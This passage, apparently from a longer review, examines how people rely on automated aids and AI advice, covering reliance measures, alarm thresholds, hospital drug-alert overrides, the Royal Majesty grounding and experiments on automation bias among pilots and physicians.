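| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
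| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 76% | 80% |

Anna and Ben have the same agreement and switch rates. But Anna mostly switches when the aid is right, while Ben switches 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Anna is more accurate than the aid, and Ben is less accurate.

The over-reliance measure overstates how often the aid misled Anna. She accepted wrong advice in 12 of 20 cases, but in ten of those 12 she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Relative self-reliance excludes these ten cases. In the other ten, where the aid could have misled her, she resisted it eight times. However, because the measure excludes shared mistakes, it also doesn't count the times a person catches one on a second look.

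Carla, who always follows the aid, scores zero for relative self-reliance but is more accurate than Ben. If she can't tell good advice from bad, following all of it is her best policy. Averaging the two relative measures would hide the difference between Ben and Carla, who would both get 50%. The average doesn't account for the fact that, when they disagreed with the aid, it was right twice as often as they were.

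When the answer is a number, such as a forecast, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first expects a patient to stay 10 days, the aid predicts 20 and the doctor settles on 14, the weight is 0.4. Like the switch rate, the weight measures how much the aid influenced the doctor, but not whether that influence was justified.

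### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that used at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. They found three views of what the term means:

- In the traditional view, which ten studies took, people should end up accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Their first answer doesn't matter.
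- In the appropriateness view, which another ten took, the important cases are those in which the person and the AI first disagreed, as in Schemmer and colleagues' measures.
- In the dominance view, which two took, the question is whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse.

The same decision can have a different label in each view. If a person starts with a wrong answer and then accepts correct advice, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Formulas with the same name may also differ. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide over-reliance by the number of initial disagreements, not the number of wrong recommendations. On that definition, Anna's over-reliance is 2 out of 30, or 7%, instead of 60%. Readers can compare rates of over-reliance between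 studies only after checking how each study calculated them.

The evidence has other limits. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, mostly online crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI. In 20 studies, at least some participants answered before they saw the advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the relative measures, but an alarm in a control room often sounds before the operator has formed an opinion. Answering first may also make people more likely to defend their answer, so the results may not carry over to aids that give advice first. The studies also mostly used tasks with a definite right answer, which many uses of generative AI lack.

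### Whether trust is still worth measuring

Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may greatly trust a system because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong, and others may have to rely on a system they distrust. The invented example supports this argument, since Anna and Ben might well give the aid the same trust rating. The review makes a good case against using trust scores as a measure of appropriate reliance, but it lists which measures researchers used and does not calculate how closely the two are related.

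This is compatible with Lee and See's view that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They warn against defining trust as behaviour because its effects would then be impossible to separate from those of workload or self-confidence. Case-by-case scores show that Ben accepts too much wrong advice, but not why. He may trust the aid too much, have no time to check it, or have a supervisor who questions every departure from it. Training that lowers his trust would help only if trust is the cause. Otherwise it might make him reject good advice as well.

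The experiments suggest that trust has a limited effect on reliance. In the pasteurisation plant, operators' use of the automation changed with their trust and self-confidence over time. In the camouflaged-soldier study, an explanation raised both trust and reliance. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, by contrast, feedback changed reliance while trust ratings stayed about the same. To find out whether staff use an aid well, an organisation should therefore score their decisions first, then ask about trust, workload and confidence to explain any errors.

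Decisions are harder to score at work than in a laboratory, because someone has to establish the right answer. Balfe and colleagues had no record of which routes would have been best, so they counted every intervention by a signaller as disuse of the automation, whether it prevented a delay or caused one.

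## False alarms, missed events and responses to warnings

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an aid's warnings, from reliance, which is not checking for oneself while the aid is silent. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than in research on advice.

One of Meyer's examples is a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A compliant pilot deals with the ice as soon as the light comes on. A reliant pilot does not look for signs of ice while the light is off, and so will make an omission error if the sensor misses any ice. False alarms should lower compliance because they give the pilot reason to doubt the light when it is on, while misses should lower reliance because they give reason to doubt it when it is off.

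### Rare events and false warnings

How far a warning deserves compliance depends on its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true. If p is the share of cases in which the event occurs, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose the event occurs in one case in 1,000, and the aid has a 99% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 events, and the aid will warn of 99 of them. It will also warn in 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so only 99 of its 5,094 warnings, about 2%, will be true. Users therefore have poor grounds for complying with a warning but excellent grounds for relying on the aid's silence, which will be wrong only once in almost 95,000 cases.

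The aid distinguishes events from harmless cases well. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 4, higher than that of any aid in the experiments on combining judgements. But harmless cases outnumber events by 999 to one, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than true ones. If the organisation used the same aid only on a group in which the event occurs in one case in 100, about 17% of warnings would be true.

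A designer can also raise the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the aid warns. The table shows the effect on 100,000 cases if the aid's sensitivity stays the same.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Events caught | Events missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 81% | 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
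| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

Raising the threshold from the first setting to the second removes 3,996 false warnings and adds four misses. This is worthwhile unless a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false warning. Raising it from the third setting to the fourth removes only 90 false warnings and adds 21 misses, or about four fewer false warnings for each additional miss.

Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume missed events are worse than false alarms. But the hits in the table only help if people act on the warnings. If users of the first setting responded to a random half of its warnings, they would catch about 50 events. Users of the third setting would catch 81 if they responded to every warning, even though that setting detects fewer events than the first.

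### When ignoring a warning is rational

Sometimes a user cannot check a warning and can only act on it or ignore it. If q is the share of warnings that are true, acting is worthwhile when

q × cost of a missed event > (1 − q) × cost of an unnecessary response

When 2% of warnings are true, users should answer every warning if a missed event is more than about 50 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Otherwise, they should ignore them all.

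Most people answer some alarms and ignore others. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that the large majority of participants used probability matching, answering about half of the alarms if half were true. Matching is never the best policy if people choose at random which alarms to answer. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers a random 30 will, on average, miss 21 events and respond unnecessarily 21 times, for 42 errors. Ignoring every alarm would produce only 30 errors. If a miss counts as ten unnecessary responses, the weighted total is 231 for matching and 70 for answering every alarm.

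Matching makes more sense if people have other evidence and use it to pick out the true alarms. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who answers 30% of them could in principle be answering exactly the right ones, but in practice people select imperfectly. When airport security screeners worked with a simulated explosives detector whose alarms were true only 30% of the time, they ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult items. A low response rate can therefore reflect either good judgement or dangerous neglect, depending on which warnings people ignored.

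### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should not make people watch more closely while the aid is silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) at the University of Illinois tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and monitor gauges for system failures. One group had no aid, a second had an alert that was always right, and the other two had alerts that were 60% reliable. Over ten system failures, one of these alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

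| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond under high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges under low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The pilots whose aid mostly missed failures behaved as Meyer's distinction predicts. After an alert, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid, but they watched them far more the rest of the time. Those whose aid mostly gave false alarms were slow to look, and then took about seven seconds longer than pilots with the perfect aid to examine the gauges and respond. They also watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, which suggests that false alarms lowered their reliance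 too. But their aid also missed one failure, so some of this watching was justified.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) removed that ambiguity with a different task in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After practice, each did 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. Both imperfect aids were again 60% reliable, but now one aid's 32 errors were all false alarms and the other's 32 were all misses.

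Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with a perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds. They were also less sensitive in detecting failures, with a d′ of 2.0, against 2.6 with the miss-prone aid and 3.0 with no aid. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even though their aid never missed a failure and they had no need to look at the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms weaken both compliance and reliance, whereas misses weaken only reliance, so false alarms do more harm overall.

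The evidence that false alarms affect both responses is fairly good, but the reason is unclear. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid in eight, so the interruptions alone may explain part of the difference. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses and may lead people to consider the whole aid unreliable. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm that was almost certain to come, rather than because they distrusted silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because the students responded slowly, but they do not rule it out.

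The claim that false alarms do more harm overall is weaker. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots performed better when the aid had a lower alert threshold. With ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 cases, pilots' sensitivity was 1.9. A second group, whose aid gave 16 false alarms and four misses, reached 3.4 and also steered more accurately. The aid was only slightly more sensitive in the second experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain. One difference from the gauge experiment is that, even with the lower threshold, about 70% of the warnings were true, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending the result to systems in which fewer than half of warnings are true.

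Task difficulty also matters. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) found that even an aid with 60% reliability improved performance in a hard search for military targets, though telling people to give priority to a false-alarm-prone aid worsened performance.

A later experiment, reported in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018), did not find this asymmetry. Participants did a simulated baggage screening task with an aid prone either to false alarms or to misses. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily and others to be cautious, to test whether people prefer an aid that shares their own bias. The experiment found no such preference. People responded faster to bags that contained a target when the aid was miss-prone, but neither accuracy nor response times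 showed that false alarms were generally worse than misses. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), suggests that the earlier effect may be less robust than it seemed.

Both results may be right. Bartlett's aid was 95% reliable, so participants saw few errors of either kind, and they had no steering task that a false alarm could distract them from. The Illinois experiments probably understate the harm from misses. Failures occurred in half of the gauge trials, so students with the miss-prone aid kept checking the gauges and agreed with the aid on only 5% of its misses. Few people would watch a gauge that closely for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

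### Drug alerts in hospitals

When prescribing software warns of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, the doctor can usually override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of alerts about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 80% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

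Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts its software produced in 2023. The prescribed drug was the same as the one on the patient's allergy list in only 10% of alerts, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of all alerts, the patient had already received the prescribed drug, often after the hospital had recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues think the hospital might be able to suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. But a record that a patient received a drug does not prove that they tolerated it, and some of those earlier doses may have followed a careless override.

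Many overridden alerts are technically correct. For example, the heart drugs candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, so an alert about the combination is correct, but it may not help the doctor if the patient's potassium is normal. Air traffic controllers complained similarly about nuisance alerts from the conflict probe.

Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, measured false alarms and missed problems at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. Pharmacists examined 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had rated severe. They judged 17% to be wrong, such as warnings about potassium in products that contain very little of it. Of the 535 correct alerts, only 105 mattered for the patient concerned. The positive predictive value was therefore 83% when all medically correct alerts were counted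 as true, and 16% when only those that mattered for the patient were. Better drug rules would remove the wrong alerts, but removing the unneeded ones requires software that uses laboratory results and information about the rest of the patient's treatment. The software also missed many problems. Of the pharmacists' 244 interventions, 158 did not come from an alert.

If most alerts are unneeded, most overrides should be appropriate, but estimates vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which 29% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the type of alert. In American primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. Some of the others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp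 fall in blood pressure.

Staff can override many alerts that deserve action even when most of their overrides are correct. According to the German review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, staff would rightly override about 76, wrongly override 14 and accept ten. Even if all ten accepted alerts deserved action, staff would have overridden about 14 of the 24 that did, or more than half.

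People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts because too many of them are irrelevant. An override rate can't establish this, since an attentive doctor should also override an unneeded alert. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of fatigue. They argue that similar override rates for all types of alert would suggest fatigue, whereas different rates may mean that users misjudge a particular type. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. These rates are consistent with fatigue, but also with a system whose alerts were almost equally useless in both groups. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a sustained fall, from an established baseline,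 in how often people respond appropriately, which requires judging the responses as well as counting overrides.

### Fewer and graded alerts

The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, also described in the German review. The units introduced software that warned only of drug combinations that matter in intensive care. Staff then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations and properly monitored more of those they still gave, and patients had shorter stays. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial partly compares selective alerts with no alerts.

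Showing only serious alerts does not guarantee that prescribers will accept them. A hospital in Leuven, Belgium, limited its drug interaction alerts to very severe combinations, and the software produced fewer than one alert per 100 prescriptions. Prescribers still overrode 88% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A prescriber may deliberately choose such a combination for a particular patient and monitor the patient closely.

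Another approach is to grade alerts by severity so that the most severe stand out. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two American hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, based on data from 2004. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the one that didn't. A rate of 100% suggests that the software may have prevented clinicians from overriding these alerts, in which case it is weak evidence on whether grading helps them judge.

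Alerts can also be graded by how certain the aid is. Wickens and Colcombe tested this by adding a middle level for aircraft that would pass close to the limit, and found no general benefit. With the higher threshold, pilots steered slightly worse than they did with simple alerts. After a middle-level alert, the pilot still has to work out whether there is a danger. This differs from grading by severity, which shows a doctor how much harm to expect if the danger is real.

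It is still uncertain whether drug interaction alerts protect patients. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

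## Accepting wrong advice and failing to check

Doctors override most drug alerts, but people can also rely too much on an aid. They may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission).

Researchers attribute both errors to automation bias, the use of an aid's output in place of one's own checking. The term comes from research on people who make decisions with an aid. Complacency, a term from research on people who watch over automation, means monitoring a system less closely than the task requires. The concepts overlap because someone who stops looking at the gauges will miss whatever the aid misses.

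### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made both errors on one voyage. On 9 June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver, and a radar screen showed the officers its position on a map. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs what went wrong.

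About 52 minutes after departure, the connection to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and does not account for drift. It chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" (no satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in very small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest while the map showed it on course.

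The officers did check the ship's position, but mostly against the same faulty data. Every hour they plotted it on a paper chart, as the master required, using coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position had differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were essentially identical, so the alarm did not sound. The depth alarm could have provided up to 40 minutes' warning at its usual setting of 3 metres, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

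The ship's one independent source of position was Loran-C, a radio navigation system, which showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. The second officer did not consult it because he considered it a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems, since officers who did so regularly should have noticed the discrepancy.

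That evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought he didn't need to because the displays showed the ship on track. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights, and blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

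The crew did not notice the GPS fault for about 34 hours, rather than the 24 that Lee and See give. This was an error of omission, because the officers were waiting for an alarm that never sounded. The second officer came closer to an error of commission by acting on the wrong position even though the missing buoy and the strange lights contradicted it. The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It named their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

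The officers had some reason to be confident, because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. An accident report cannot show how often crews make such errors, or whether this crew would have navigated better with less automation. Experiments can compare people with and without an aid.

### Experiments with simulated flight

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target and respond to events shown on a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that monitored the gauges and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to mention an event and sometimes recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew this.

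When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time, so the events were not simply hard to notice. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which some automated functions failed without warning and a false message reported an engine fire. Many pilots missed the failures, and nearly all of those who saw the fire message shut the engine down, although other indicators showed that it was running normally. Some later remembered other signs of fire that were never there. The study had no comparison group without automation, so it is weaker evidence that the automation caused the errors.

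The best-known experiments on complacency measured how well people notice that automation has failed, which is slightly different from whether they accept wrong advice. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants and alternated between these levels every ten minutes for others.

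Participants whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges detected nearly all failures, whether or not reliability varied. Participants could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one, but those with a consistent system seem to have looked less when they had other work to do.

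### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used these and other findings to argue that complacency and automation bias have overlapping causes. In their account, people with several tasks shift attention away from the one a machine seems to be doing well. How much they do this depends on the system's reliability and consistency, their workload, and their attitudes to automation. As long as the system works, skipping checks does no harm and saves effort, so people learn to skip more of them. If they notice a failure, they trust the system less and check more for a while.

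This account explains why a highly reliable aid can be risky, because its users rarely see it fail and so little interrupts the learning. The risk also depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the aid does. The account explains errors of omission fairly directly, since a person who is not looking at the gauges has no other way to find what the aid missed.

Errors of commission are harder to explain, because some people follow wrong advice after looking at the evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people can look at information without taking it in. The Royal Majesty's officers read coordinates every hour from a screen that also displayed "SOL" and "DR". They knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them before the grounding.

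Inattention is probably only part of the explanation. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that errors of omission came from lapses of vigilance, while errors of commission came partly from failing to consider other information and partly from believing that the aid's judgement was superior. A person who believes this may understand that a gauge contradicts the aid and still follow the aid. Better displays might help someone who overlooked the gauge but would do little for someone who had decided to discount it.

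In the same experiment, students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. In the study of airline pilots, however, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt more responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Employers should therefore not assume that warning experienced staff about accountability will change how they behave.

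Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
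|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not include their accuracy without a suggestion, and the cases with wrong suggestions may have differed in difficulty, so the advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. But wrong advice is the most likely reason that groups with nearly the same accuracy after correct suggestions differed so much after wrong ones.

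### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone who constantly watches a reliable system will neglect tasks that need attention more. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call a person complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once.

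A simple model of inspection illustrates this. Suppose a system develops λ faults per hour, each hour of an undetected fault costs h, and each check costs c in time and attention. If a person checks every T hours, a fault will on average go unnoticed for T/2 hours, so the cost per hour is

c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose an hour of an undetected fault is 50 times as bad as the effort of one check, and faults occur once in 100 hours. The person should then check every two hours. If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to 20 hours. The average fault would then go unnoticed for ten hours instead of one, even though the person is checking as often as they should. The expected harm from faults would still fall to a tenth of what it was.

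By this standard, the low detection rates in the 1993 experiment are not enough to show complacency. Participants also had to steer and manage fuel, and may have been right to give those tasks most of their attention. To find out, a researcher would need to know how much each task was worth and record how often participants looked at the gauges. People with a consistent system detected fewer failures than people with a variable one, which shows that consistency affects monitoring but does not show which group was closer to the optimum.

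Manzey and colleagues come closer to a proper test in their space capsule experiments. They define which readings a person needs to verify each diagnosis, so they can show that participants skipped necessary checks. But their standard requires full verification every time, which may be too strict for an aid that is almost always right. An operator who checks a sample of its diagnoses might use their time better than one who checks them all.

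The objection is a weaker excuse for the crew of the Royal Majesty. In the open ocean, an error of several miles might do no harm, and occasional comparisons with Loran-C would have been enough. The officers should have checked more often near the shoals off Nantucket, where a wrong position was much more dangerous, and when warning signs that evening made a fault more likely than the GPS's long record suggested. They already visited the chart room every hour to plot a position, and reading a second receiver there would have taken little extra time.

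### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical research often measures automation bias by counting "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice. A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues was long the standard reference on the subject. Most studies it covered emphasised that decision support improved performance overall. The few that counted negative consultations found rates of 6% to 11%.

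*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI model. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The estimates came from a real model rather than a simulated one, and about half were highly accurate while the rest contained substantial errors.

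With the model, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. But doctors often need to know whether the share of tumour cells exceeds a threshold, since a genetic test on a sample with too few of them can give a false negative. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the model's side. The experts did so in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

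The reported automation bias rate of 7% represents the 38 negative consultations as a share of all estimates made with the model, including those in which its advice was correct or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among the cases in which the model could have misled someone. The average error fell, but when experts followed the model across the threshold, more estimates became wrong than became right. A laboratory that cares mainly about the threshold might therefore be less impressed by the model than one that cares about average accuracy.

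The number of negative consultations was the same with and without time pressure, at 19 each. But the estimates in these consultations were further from the truth under time pressure, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Experts also moved further towards the model's estimates under time pressure, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its answer). More experienced experts moved less. The score fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so the least and most experienced groups would differ by about 0.18.

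Moving an estimate partway towards the model's is reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. The experts moved less when the model's estimates were poor, but they still gave those estimates some weight.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody did the task twice without the model. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 23% one day may say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone used the model in the second round.

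### The Qazi trial

Randomised trials can avoid these problems by giving different advice to comparable groups. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report such a trial, conducted with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

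Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the 264 answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with the partly wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with the partly wrong ones.

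These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups scored equally on those, the gap on the other three would have been about 23 points. Physicians were also free to ignore the recommendations, and about 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even greater.

Qazi and colleagues' trial is good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, even after a course that covered the problem. But half of its cases had wrong advice, so its overall scores do not estimate how physicians would perform with a model that errs less often. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot distinguish physicians who were misled by wrong advice from those who would have failed the case alone and only missed the help that correct advice would have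 given. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a way to reduce the effect of wrong advice.

### Whether the source matters

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argued that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter, or hears a confident but wrong opinion from a colleague, may also settle on the wrong diagnosis. If so, the trial demonstrates a general weakness in diagnostic reasoning, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

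To settle this, a trial would need to give physicians the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, and randomise whether they believe the advice comes from an AI or a colleague. A third group should receive none. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would measure the harm, and comparing the two supposed sources would show whether automation adds to it. The researchers should also record which evidence physicians consult, because automation bias implies that people check less, which diagnostic scores alone cannot establish.

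If doctors tend to accept any confident suggestion, whether from a person or a machine, a course on the limits of AI would be a poor remedy. Even if a colleague's mistakes were equally persuasive, they would mislead only a few doctors, so a hospital choosing an aid would still have to worry about harm from wrong advice that a faulty aid can give to everyone who uses it.

An experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians comes close to the missing comparison. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked them to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in six fictitious patients, before and after seeing a test result. In the main part of the experiment, each physician was randomly assigned to see either only AI predictions or only results from the familiar urine dipstick test. Both were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly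 clearing 60% of patients without one.

Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI. They therefore showed no special deference to the machine. However, the AI was compared with a test that physicians have used for years rather than with a colleague's opinion, so their caution may reflect unfamiliarity with the AI.

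At the AI's stated accuracy, a positive result raises a patient's risk from 50% to 67%, while a negative result lowers it to 25%, so a negative result is more informative. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In another part of the experiment, where physicians saw both results for the same patient, they counted the dipstick again although the AI's prediction already took it into account. People can therefore give an aid too little weight overall and also misinterpret its results.

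Two other experiments, with a total of 223 physicians, tested whether physicians learn from experience that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their classification. In the second, the drug had no effect on anyone.

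In both experiments, physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the results that it was wrong. In the second, they also failed to realise that the drug was useless. In the first, neither their attitudes to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

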